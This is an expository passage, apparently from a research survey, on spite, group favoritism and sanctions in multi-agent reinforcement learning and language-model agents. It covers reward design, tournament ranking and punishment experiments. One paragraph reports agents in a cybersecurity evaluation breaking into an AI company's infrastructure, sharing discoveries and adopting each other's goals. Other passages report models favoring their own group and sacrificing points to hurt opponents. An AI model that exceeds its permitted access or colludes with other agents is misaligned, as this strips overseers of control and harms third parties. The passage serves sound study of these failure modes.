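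Suppose five insiders can each gain 1 through an action that reduces one outsider's reward by 20. The action changes the team's reward by $5 - 20w_{\text{out}}$, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the weight on the outsider's reward, so the team avoids the action only when $w_{\text{out}}$ is above 1/4. With a weight of 0.2, the team's reward includes some of the outsider's loss but still rises by 1, so the team takes the action.

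The threshold rises with team size. For $n$ insiders it is $n/20$, so a weight of 0.3 restrains a team of five but not a team of ten. A team of more than twenty goes ahead even if it counts the outsider as an equal, because the insiders together gain more than the outsider loses. If the reward uses the insiders' average instead of their total, the threshold is 1/20 for any team size, so the same weight can have quite different effects in different designs.

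A weight of zero means indifference, not spite. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same distinction on a scale where −1 means an agent values harm to others as much as its own welfare, 0 means it ignores them, and 1 means it values their welfare as much as its own. The 2025 paper also assumes that an agent has the same level of altruism toward everyone it meets, which rules out an agent that is kind to teammates and hostile to strangers. The next table shows when the distinction between indifference and spite matters. In each case the outsider loses 20, and the entries give the change in the team's reward.

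| Effect on each of five insiders | $w_{\text{out}} = 1/2$ | $w_{\text{out}} = 0$ | $w_{\text{out}} = -1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 | −5 | +5 | +15 |
| No change | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Loses 1 | −15 | −5 | +5 |

Indifferent and spiteful teams both harm an outsider when doing so raises the team's own reward, and the outsider fares no better against the indifferent team. Only the spiteful team still does harm when it lowers the team's own reward. As with the attacks in Gathering, removing the gain takes away only the indifferent team's reason to act, and even that team may continue because the behavior is already learned.

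In a zero-sum contest, a team that is indifferent to outsiders plays the same way as a spiteful one. The outsiders' total is minus the insiders' total, so the team's reward becomes $(1 - w_{\text{out}})$ times the insiders' total, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the weight on the outsiders' rewards. Every weight below 1 therefore ranks the available actions in the same order, whether it is negative (spite), zero (indifference) or as high as 0.9.

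### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI used self-play to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019. The reward was fully shared within each team, and the opposing team's reward had a negative weight. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the reward in detail.

Heroes earned points for progress such as gaining gold and destroying towers, as well as for winning. A parameter named "team spirit" then mixed each hero's own reward with the team average, using the formula at the start of this section. At a team spirit of 0 each hero kept its own reward, and at 1 all five received the average. OpenAI also subtracted the enemies' average reward from every hero's reward. Together the two steps give

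$$u_i = (1-\tau)\,r_i + \tau\,\bar r_{\text{team}} - \bar r_{\text{enemy}}$$

Team spirit $\tau$ appears only in the first two terms, so the weights on the five enemies add up to −1 at any value of $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ the reward is the difference between the two teams' averages, which is the competitive orientation applied to teams instead of individuals.

Without the subtraction, both teams could earn reward at the same time by peacefully collecting gold. With it, a hero who gains gold lowers the reward of every hero on the other team. A hero who dies receives a penalty of 1, which adds 0.2 to the reward of each of its five opponents. In the earlier example, a team with this reward would gain 5 per member from making an outsider lose 20, and would still gain if the action took up to 4 points from each member.

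OpenAI wanted to end training with a team spirit of 1 but started lower so that heroes got clearer feedback on their own fighting. In a short comparison, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very beginning, but 0.5 soon overtook it. When OpenAI repeated the training with a simpler schedule, team spirit began at 0.3 and moved toward 0.8 after thirteen days. In that run, skill dropped as agents began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that either side can then take. The original run had introduced the item only after team spirit reached 1, and OpenAI suspects that the Rapier made rewards too variable for agents to learn from.

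The negative weight suits Dota 2 because one team can win only if the other loses. For the same reason, the agents' play cannot show whether they would harm an opponent for no gain in a game where both sides could do well. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) uses the same structure in a battlefield game. All Blue agents receive an identical reward for getting more of them to a target alive, and Red's reward is the negative of Blue's.

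### Favoring insiders and harming outsiders

OpenAI set the reward inside the team and the reward across teams separately. People's attitudes toward their own group and toward rival groups also seem to be separate. Psychologists distinguish "ingroup love," a willingness to make sacrifices to help one's own group, from "outgroup hate," a willingness to make sacrifices to hurt another group. In a 2010 experiment cited by McKee and colleagues, Carsten De Dreu found that people's prosociality affected how much they would do for their own side, but not their readiness to hurt the other (*Social value orientation moderates ingroup love but not outgroup hate in competitive intergroup conflict*). Measuring how well an agent treats its teammates may therefore reveal little about $w_{\text{out}}$.

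Agents can also acquire a group bias that no designer wrote into a reward. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which placed fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies. In each society, eight copies of one model, split into two groups with arbitrary names, spent ten rounds dividing points among one another. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

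When agents could not keep any points, the group name alone produced strong favoritism. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a sizable effect, the median gap between insider and outsider was about 6 points. When agents could keep points for themselves, that gap fell to about 2, and what they had seen others do mattered more. In this condition, the ten rounds of history added between 3.5 and 8 points to the gap on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models.

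Chen then replaced the real history with scripted histories. After agents saw everyone share equally, their favoritism was close to zero. After they saw their own group favor the other side, they favored the other side too. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to observed behavior rather than acting out of fixed group loyalty.

This is evidence about favoritism, not spite, because the task let agents refuse to give to an outsider but not take away what the outsider had. Even agents whose own groupmates had robbed and blamed them mostly kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of rewarding the other group.

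In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured hostility in simulated societies of language-model agents while varying two kinds of threat. Threats to a group's material conditions raised hostility directly. Threats to its values had a weaker effect. They raised hostility only when there was no material threat, and only by increasing agents' bias toward their own group. Peaceful contact between groups limited escalation. The direct effect of material threat resembles the attacks over scarce apples in Gathering more than a wish to harm outsiders for its own sake.

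*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) simulates agents that act on needs such as affiliation and competence. When a second group was present, agents fought mainly against the other group, and bonds within each group grew stronger. Fighting can therefore decrease within a group while increasing between groups, and a test limited to teammates would show this as an improvement.

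*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) examines how individual bias spreads among 100 simulated agents. Each agent holds opinions and learns to trust others more after agreeing with them. Caticha and colleagues gave every agent one of two meaningless labels and made some agents perceive more agreement with holders of one label and less with holders of the other. When the bias favored an agent's own label, the population split along the labels or into camps unrelated to them, depending on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it. A bias toward the other label could instead produce conflicting loyalties. Because the bias was built in, the model does not explain where bias comes from, and it represents distrust rather than harm. The results show that testing agents one at a time is not enough to predict how a population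 will divide.

The insiders may also differ from the group the designer intended. Caticha and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. The agents had separate tasks, but they exchanged discoveries, divided the work and adopted one another's goals.

Chen found that GPT-6 Astra's even-handedness depended on the behavior around it. In the live societies, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it had opened every game with an even split and so encountered only even splits. When Chen gave it a scripted history in which each group favored its own members, it gave insiders 5.6 points more than outsiders. Claude Opus 5.5, which also split evenly in the live societies, gave insiders only 0.8 points more after the same kind of history.

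## Ranking against absolute score in tournaments and self-play

OpenAI wrote a negative weight on the enemy team into OpenAI Five's reward. A training scheme can also create such a weight implicitly, by keeping the agents that beat the others. Agents are then selected for a relative objective, such as rank or score difference, which depends on doing better than others, rather than an absolute objective, which depends only on an agent's own score.

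### Where rank enters training

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve along with it. It works best in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play provably reaches an optimal policy in some of these games, given enough capacity and computing power (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*), but this guarantee does not extend to working with people.

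An agent that trains only against its latest version can become worse at beating older ones. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore keep a buffer of past copies and draw some of the agent's opponents from it. A league trains several lines of agents together, some of them only to find weaknesses in the others. In population-based training, many copies learn in parallel, and the algorithm periodically replaces the weakest with slightly altered copies of the strongest.

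Rank can enter through the reward, if a win earns +1 whatever the margin. It can also enter through the rating that developers use to compare agents. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player's expected result against an opponent is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opp}}-R_{\text{own}})/400}}$$

where $R_{\text{own}}$ and $R_{\text{opp}}$ are the two ratings. After a game, the player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected result, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. With a constant of 32 and equal ratings, the winner takes 16 points from the loser. Ratings are therefore zero-sum even when the underlying game is not. Lastly, rank enters through selection, since a copy can survive either by improving or because the others got worse.

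Ranking agents rewards harm only if they can affect one another. When copies play one another, one can raise its rank by lowering another's score. Copies that each play alone in a separate simulator can't lower one another's scores, so ranking them picks out the best scorer.

### When harming a rival pays

Suppose each of $n$ agents maximizes its own score minus the mean score of its $n-1$ rivals:

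$$V_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

This places a weight of $-1/(n-1)$ on each rival's score. If the agent pays $c$ to take $d$ from one rival, $V_i$ changes by $-c + d/(n-1)$, which is a gain when

$$d > c\,(n-1)$$

With two agents, harming a rival improves an agent's relative score whenever the rival loses more points than the agent does. With 40, the rival must lose more than 39 times as many. An agent maximizing relative score would therefore give up as many as 100 of its own points to destroy 100 of a rival's when $n = 2$, but only about 2.6 when $n = 40$. An agent maximizing absolute score would give up none. If the agent loses no points by harming a rival, doing so improves its relative score at any $n$.

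Harming rivals can still improve an agent's relative score in a large field. If an action lowers the agent's own score by $c$ once and takes $d$ from every rival, such as fouling a resource they all use, the rivals' average falls by $d$. The agent therefore gains relative to that average whenever $d > c$, however many rivals there are.

Prizes also tend to depend on rank, and a small loss inflicted on a rival just ahead can change the order. Suppose the top two of 40 entrants have 102 and 100 points. If the runner-up gives up 1 point to destroy 4 of the leader's, it wins by 99 to 98, even though its score relative to the mean falls by about 0.9.

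### Why small populations favor spite

Biologists reached the same formula by asking which behavior natural selection preserves. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare mutant can beat once everyone else uses it. The standard definition assumes an infinite population, in which one mutant has no effect on the average. Schaffer's *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988) extended it to finite populations, where a stable player acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as raise its own. This tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

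Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, writes out the condition for a population of $N$ that plays in separate games of $n$ players each. A strategy is stable if, for every possible mutant,

$$\pi_{\text{mutant}} \le \frac{(n-1)\,\pi_{\text{in}} + (N-n)\,\pi_{\text{out}}}{N-1}$$

where $\pi_{\text{in}}$ is the payoff of the others in the mutant's game and $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is the payoff of players in the other games. The right-hand side is the average payoff of everyone except the mutant. A stable strategy therefore maximizes the player's own payoff minus the mean of all the others, which is the objective above with $N$ in place of $n$. The mutant's opponents make up a share $(n-1)/(N-1)$ of the comparison. As the number of unaffected outsiders grows, this share approaches zero and players simply maximize their own payoffs. If the whole population plays in a single game,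 the share is 1.

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt, a player can lower its own score and still rise in the ranking. With the earlier payoffs, each player gets 2 for joint hunting, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone. In a round-robin of four hunters, each plays three games and scores 6. If one switches to foraging, it scores 3 and the other three score 2 each, so it comes first with half its former score. A scheme that copies the top scorer would then spread foraging, even though every player scored more when all four hunted. In a round-robin of 40, the same switch would put the forager last, with 39 against 74 for each hunter.

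*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* describes a harsher model by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz, in which selection acts on each player's payoff minus its opponent's, regardless of population size. Hunters then lose by 3 to every non-hunter and draw with each other, so their share shrinks from any starting point. If only a fraction $\beta$ of the opponent's payoff is subtracted, joint hunting is stable only while $\beta$ is below 1/4.

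Setting a minimum score does not solve the problem. In Ireland's example, four players in two pairs earn 2 each until a mutant lowers its own payoff to −1 and its opponent's to −10. The other three players now average −2, so the mutant is ahead and its strategy can spread. Ireland considers a rule under which a strategy can spread only if its first user avoids a loss. This rule blocks that mutant, but it still allows one that halves its own payoff to 1 and leaves its opponent with −10.

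In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) apply Schaffer's concept to small groups such as neighboring countries. They find that players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject a wider range of peaceful divisions in favor of fighting than self-interested players do. In the earlier example of two agents dividing 10 units, if the population has four members, each agent places a weight of −1/3 on the other's payoff. This raises the smallest share it accepts from 3 to 4, which halves the range of acceptable divisions.

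### A tournament in two halves

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a way to rank entrants without giving them an incentive to harm each other. He considers contests in which people submit programs for games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and every program plays every other. Most contests rank their entrants because it is hard to reward them in proportion to their points. Paying by points (say, $100 for 100 points) would pay people merely for entering, and charging a fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling rules. The real prize is also often attention and prestige, which organizers can't distribute by formula.

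Suppose a program occasionally gets a chance to lower its opponent's score by 100 points, undetected and without losing any points itself. A program designed only to maximize its own score has no reason to do this, but one designed to maximize its rank would always do it, even at a small loss to its own score. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points, but expects more opportunities in complex games. The incentive also depends on the number of entrants, but if only two have a realistic chance of winning and can recognize each other, their match is effectively zero-sum no matter how many others enter.

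His solution is to split the entrants into groups A and B, for example at random. Each program in A plays every program in B but none in A. The organizers then rank the programs within each group by the points they earned against the other group. No program competes for rank with its opponents, so an opponent's loss can't improve its position. In Ireland's terms, the opponents' share of the comparison falls to zero.

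Programs in a split contest still benefit from scoring points, so they will still exploit an opponent when doing so raises their score. Rankings also favor gambles, and splitting the contest doesn't fix this. A program that has a 10 percent chance of scoring 100 and winning, and otherwise scores nothing, can be a better entry than one that reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth.

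Splitting the contest provides less information about each program. With 40 entrants, a round-robin tests each program against 39 others. Oesterheld gives 19 for the split contest, although an even split would supply 20. If opponents are independent draws from the same pool, the uncertainty in a program's average score rises by about 40 percent. This matters less in large contests, but small ones need the protection of splitting more.

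Outside observers can restore the incentive to submit spiteful programs by announcing an unofficial ranking that entrants care about. If the organizers publish the programs, anyone can run the full round-robin and announce a different winner. Even without the programs, an observer can compare raw scores across the groups, and in a large contest this comparison is statistically sound because both groups faced similar opponents.

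If the organizers published only each program's distance from the top of its group, readers could still use near-identical entries to compare the groups' top scores. Suppose both groups contain a program that always defects, and it finishes 30 points below the top in A and 50 below in B. If it scored about the same in both, B's winner scored about 20 points higher than A's. Publishing only the order prevents this comparison, but it also hides how close the runners-up came. A close second place then earns less credit, which strengthens the incentive to gamble.

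Population-based training could use the same split, with copies competing for survival within one group and earning their scores against the other. However, learning agents change with experience, unlike submitted programs, which play by fixed rules. An agent in A could therefore gain by provoking B's agents into harsher play, if this hurt its rivals in A more than it hurt the agent itself.

### Subtracting a baseline and subtracting a rival

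Many training methods subtract something from an agent's score without creating a relative objective. Policy-gradient methods such as A3C and PPO learn from an action's advantage, the return minus a baseline $b$ such as the critic's estimate. If the action cannot affect $b$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\big]$$

where $R$ is the return and $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the action. The baseline drops out because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so a push applied equally to every action changes nothing. It is there to reduce noise.

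Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several attempts at the same task and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Despite the method's name, the attempts don't normally compete, because they run separately and none can lower another's reward. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that in conversations of several turns, GRPO follows the ordinary policy gradient, up to a positive scale, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$ as the number of attempts $G$ grows. Piche and colleagues use a similar baseline, comparing each game with other games that began from the same random seed.

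Subtracting the score of a rival in the same game can change which action the agent learns to prefer. Suppose an agent can play fairly, which gives both players 5, or attack, which gives it 4 and its rival 1. The table shows the signal the agent learns from.

| Subtracted from the agent's score | Play fairly | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 |
| Mean of separate games, here 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
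| Rival's score in the same game | 0 | +3 |

The agent learns to play fairly in the first two cases and to attack in the third.

A group baseline is harmless only while the attempts stay separate. If several attempts at a task share a live website or a set of files, one attempt can interfere with the others, which lowers the group's mean reward and raises the interfering attempt's advantage.

### Four routes to spite

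Macé and colleagues think training might select for a spiteful goal in four ways. One is competition, which they call a direct proxy for reward. If a scheme keeps only the agent with the highest score, an agent improves its chance of being kept by harming the others, and wanting to harm them is a simple goal that produces the rewarded behavior. They would instead select agents on absolute performance and replace zero-sum games with tasks that develop the same skills.

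Spite can also raise an agent's absolute score by committing it not to yield. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a lone defector gets 5, a player who yields to a defector gets 2, and two defectors get nothing. An agent with weight $w$ on its opponent's payoff values yielding at $2 + 5w$ and mutual defection at 0, so it refuses to yield once $w$ is below −2/5. A selfish opponent who knows this will yield and take 2. The spiteful agent then gets 5, the highest absolute score in the game. This works only if opponents can detect the spite, and the advantage shrinks as spiteful agents become common, since two of them get nothing from each other. Macé and colleagues suggest removing games with this structure from training.

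A third route is imitation. People who demonstrate behavior for an AI system may retaliate even when it does them no good, and a system that copies them may learn a preference for retaliation. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict. The proposed remedies are to instruct the demonstrators and filter the data.

Finally, an agent may become spiteful by generalizing badly from training that contained little or no pressure toward spite. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. In training nobody defects, so nobody carries out the punishment, and nothing corrects its severity. Macé and colleagues propose searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalizing spiteful responses to them.

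They also suggest adding prosocial reward terms to offset any parts of the training reward that favor spite. These terms change only the reward, so if a later selection step ranks the copies by win rate, the scheme still favors those that do best at their rivals' expense.

Macé and colleagues think their remedies are only moderately more likely to help than to harm. Developers would need evidence that the changes don't make systems much less capable. Some zero-sum training is also useful for safety. In debate, for instance, two models argue opposing sides before a judge, and one wins only if the other loses. Macé and colleagues would keep zero-sum tasks where safety methods like this depend on them.

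Their other worry is that rivals may exploit a system they believe is less spiteful by offering it worse terms. They expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know what shaped the system's preferences or may have already fixed their own strategy. They also expect the remedies to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the intended goals, in which case making it a weaker bargainer is less of a loss. The worry is strongest in Chicken, where a player wins the better deal by being visibly willing to accept mutual ruin.

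### Experiments with relative, absolute and shared scores

There is little direct evidence that relative scoring makes agents spiteful. A good test would train identical agents in the same game, some on relative score and others on absolute score, then place them all in a different game where they could harm another player but wouldn't profit from it. None of the following experiments does this.

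In the closest comparison, Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, on a negotiation game. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) that they value differently. They exchange messages and then submit private proposals, and both get nothing if the proposals don't match. Each player's reward was its own points plus $\lambda$ times the other's, with $\lambda$ set to 1 (cooperative), 0 (own points only) or −1 (strictly competitive). In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the dialogues that scored above average.

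| Reward | Self-play, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Own points plus the other's | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Own points only | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The two rows use different scales, since the cooperative reward counts both players' points. Most of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often, not from better bargaining.

The strictly competitive version has no row because its average in self-play is always zero. This model learned to reach agreements with copies of itself but not with others. In early trials with people, about 95 percent of games ended without a deal, and the model did not improve against GPT-4. When making a proposal, it had learned to list the items its opponent should receive instead of the items it should receive itself, which works only if the opponent makes the same mistake.

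Liao and colleagues attribute this failure to a shortage of successful games to learn from, and the reward helps explain the shortage. With $\lambda = -1$, any unequal deal leaves one player worse off than no deal, so the players have little reason to agree. The failure is therefore not evidence of spite, but it does show that a relative objective can ruin training in a game where both sides could gain.

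Absolute scoring does not produce cooperation by itself. Piche and colleagues trained models to divide ten coins over several rounds. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players' private rock-paper-scissors hands determine who gets the higher value. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. They earn the most together when they send honest messages and give every coin to the player who values it more. The table shows average points per round for a 7-billion-parameter model trained in three ways.

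| Training | With its own kind | With greedy agents | Greedy agents' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on their own reward revealed their hands honestly and then claimed every coin. When both players claim everything, they split the coins evenly, so the player with the low valuation gains 5 points by taking coins worth 50 to the other. The reward gives no credit for the other player's loss, but a spiteful agent would act the same way, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

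Training on the sum of both rewards nearly doubled the score but left agents open to exploitation. Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues recommend, adds a term to each update. The term reinforces actions that benefit the co-player when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the co-player when the agent has been doing badly. The agents learned to return cooperation and punish greed, although two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The buffer of past opponents did not help by itself, since every run without the added term turned greedy.

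Language-model developers also train models directly on wins and losses. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues tried to improve models' reasoning by having them play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a trading game against themselves, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses the same reward for conversational games.

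Absolute scoring would change nothing in a game that is already zero-sum, such as tic-tac-toe or poker, just as indifferent and spiteful teams play alike in a zero-sum contest. Removing the incentive to make the opponent lose would require a different game.

In the trading game, by contrast, players value resources differently, so both can gain from a trade. But in a game of this kind described on TextArena's *create game* page, the player with the greater total resource value wins. A trade worth 3 to one player and 5 to the other benefits both, but the first player falls 2 points behind by accepting it. Absolute scoring would restore that player's reason to trade.

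It is unclear how that change would affect reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues report an average of 44.5 for all three games and 41.3 without the trading game. But poker alone reached 43.4, more than poker and tic-tac-toe together, so the differences between game mixtures are hard to interpret. The researchers did not try the trading game with absolute scores, and they measured skill at games and reasoning, not willingness to harm.

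Language models sometimes give up points to hurt an opponent. In a transcript from *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B cooperates at first, then sacrifices four points to lower its opponent's score. *neuralFOMO* describes this as spite-driven, but the model switched only after the opponent made an aggressive move, so retaliation is just as plausible. The transcript also doesn't show whether competitive training contributed to the behavior.

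Models can learn at least one competitive skill, inferring which side other players are on, without a competitive reward. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players hide their side. When the only reward was for winning, progress was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. They then rewarded models for correctly inferring players' hidden sides from a transcript, an absolute score that no other player's loss can raise. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 percent, and the other models for which they report completed runs also improved. The zero-sum reward may have been a less effective way to train this skill.

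## Sanctions: enforcing a norm or harming for its own sake

The Qwen model that gave up four points to lower an opponent's score may have been acting out of spite or punishing an aggressive move to discourage further aggression. A sanction, meaning any action that lowers a co-player's reward, looks the same in both cases.

Training agents never to harm others would prevent punishment that supports cooperation as well as spite. Macé and colleagues want agents to punish uncooperative behavior sometimes, but say that researchers still lack good tests for distinguishing such punishment from spite.

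Sanctions can make free-riding unprofitable in a standard laboratory game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so contributing one token costs the contributor 0.6 and brings the group 1.6. A player who keeps all 20 tokens therefore ends up with 12 more than if they had contributed them. If players can then spend 1 token to remove 3 from someone else, four such sanctions cancel the free rider's gain, and a fifth turns it into a loss. If the designer penalizes harm so heavily that nobody ever sanctions, free riders again gain 12 tokens a round.

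The change in an agent's total reward from imposing a sanction is

$$\Delta = D - c - w\ell$$

where $c$ is the cost to the agent, $\ell$ is the loss to the target and $w$ is the agent's weight on the target's reward. $D$ is the deterrent value, the reward the agent later gains because the target or an onlooker behaves better. At a cost of 1 and a loss of 3, a selfish agent ($w = 0$) sanctions only if $D$ is above 1. A spiteful agent with a weight of −1/2 gains 0.5 even when $D$ is zero. With a weight of +1/2, the agent needs a $D$ above 2.5, but it can reach that more easily if its reward also counts what the rest of the group gains. A moderate prosocial term therefore makes deterrence more expensive without ruling it out, unlike a blanket penalty on harm.

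Refusing to deal with defectors is a gentler sanction. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) let two agents disconnect before each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Disconnecting gave both agents zero for that round. A cooperator facing a defector would otherwise lose 1, so disconnecting improves its reward even if it places no value on harming the defector. When one agent always cooperated and both could disconnect at every step, cooperation dipped partway through training and then recovered. When both agents learned from scratch, cooperation did not emerge, with or without the option to disconnect.

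### People punish free riders, and sometimes contributors

Without sanctions, people in the shared-pot game typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less each round after that. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) that contributions rise when players can pay to punish one another. Groups changed every round so that no two participants met twice, which meant that if a punished player later contributed more, only strangers to the person who had paid for the punishment would benefit.

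*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter, compared groups of participants from cities around the world. In some places, people also punished those who had contributed at least as much as they had. Where this was common enough, the option to punish no longer raised contributions. Revenge may explain part of it, since high contributors are often the ones who punish, but paying to hurt a contributor does not enforce cooperation.

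*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that rules about how to punish also differ between societies. The target of a fine may not know what it was for. In *Punish and Voice*, an experiment with the same kind of game, punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm.

### Five tests

An experimenter could tell the motives apart by changing the deterrent value, the cost or the target's loss in the formula for $\Delta$ and checking whether the sanctions change. The table gives the expected results for an agent that punishes only to deter and for two kinds of spiteful agent.

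| Test | Deterrence | Generalized spite | Vengeful spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sanction follow a violation? | Yes | No, anyone within reach is a target | Yes |
| Does it stop when the target complies? | Yes | No | Not necessarily, since the past wrong remains |
| Does it persist when it cannot deter? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it scale with the offense? | Yes, up to the point where the offense no longer pays | No | Often, but it may go well past that point |
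| How does it respond to its own cost? | Stops when the cost exceeds the future benefit | Stops when the cost exceeds the value placed on the target's loss | As for generalized spite, but only toward wrongdoers |

Vengeful spite can pass the first two tests, so the most informative test is whether sanctioning persists once it has no deterrent value. An experimenter can remove that value by allowing a sanction only in the last round, by hiding it from everyone including the target, or by using a target that cannot learn. Each method is incomplete on its own. For example, a last-round sanction can still deter onlookers who will meet the agent in another game, and agents that can learn may be watching when the target cannot.

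An agent that keeps punishing when it can no longer deter anyone is not necessarily spiteful. It may be acting out of habit, or it may not have noticed that the game is about to end. Fehr and Gächter's participants punished people they would never meet again, and their punishment still helped others. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review which found that people do not seem to think about deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Much human enforcement would therefore look vengeful if judged by whether it persists when it cannot deter.

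Making sanctions require more tokens is also a weak test by itself, because it makes them less attractive under every motive. Changing the damage as well helps distinguish the motives. If each token spent removes 6 from the target's payoff instead of 3, an agent that wants only to deter can spend fewer tokens, while a spiteful agent gets twice as much harm from each one.

In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a bystander could pay to punish someone for an unfair division, and the experimenters varied the unfairness and the price. People punished less when the division was fairer or the price was higher. GPT models punished unfair divisions but not fair ones, and punished the most unfair ones more often than people did. DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair divisions at a high rate almost regardless of price, while Qwen-2.5 rarely punished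 and responded to neither factor. DeepSeek's insensitivity to price could reflect a rigid norm or a strong preference for harming the unfair party. Repeating the test where punishment could not influence anyone's behavior would help distinguish these explanations.

### Learning to enforce a pointless rule

Reinforcement learning agents have to learn how to punish as well as whom to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in a grid world where eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, forage for plentiful berries. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one color is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts earning only 1 point per berry. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has trouble learning which one caused the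 drop.

Agents can fire a punishing beam. The agent that fires loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In the "important rule" condition, eating the poisonous berry marks an agent with a new color that only the others can see. An agent that hits a marked agent receives a bounty of 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the hit removes the mark. The "silly rule" condition adds an identical taboo on a harmless berry. A third condition has no rules or bounties.

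Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a rule against it, they did, and the group earned more even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Adding the silly rule raised earnings further, but only in the middle of training. Across 15 populations per condition, groups with both rules earned significantly more than groups with only the poison rule in three of ten training periods, and two of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

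Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn it. Once enforcement is reliable, agents that eat a taboo berry promptly lose reward, so they learn to avoid each forbidden color. Consistent with this, agents first stopped hitting unmarked players, then hit marked ones more often, and only later ate fewer taboo berries. With the important rule alone, populations that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

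By the first test in the table, these agents enforce a norm, because their sanctions follow violations. But they fire for the bounty, which they collect whether or not the target changes its behavior. The researchers also placed individual agents, with learning switched off, in an empty room with one marked player. Agents still fired, and those trained with the silly rule fired sooner, even though firing ended the trial. Judged only on persistence, they would look vengeful. The bounty in their training reward is a simpler explanation, but an evaluator who did not know about it could easily miss this.

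The tests also don't show whether a norm deserves enforcement. Each hit on an agent that ate the harmless berry lowers the group's score by 20 points and prevents no harm. Hitting an unmarked agent lowers it by 55. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that some populations relapsed into hitting unmarked agents often, but only populations without the silly rule. This is possibly because they had fewer violations on which to keep practicing accurate punishment, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

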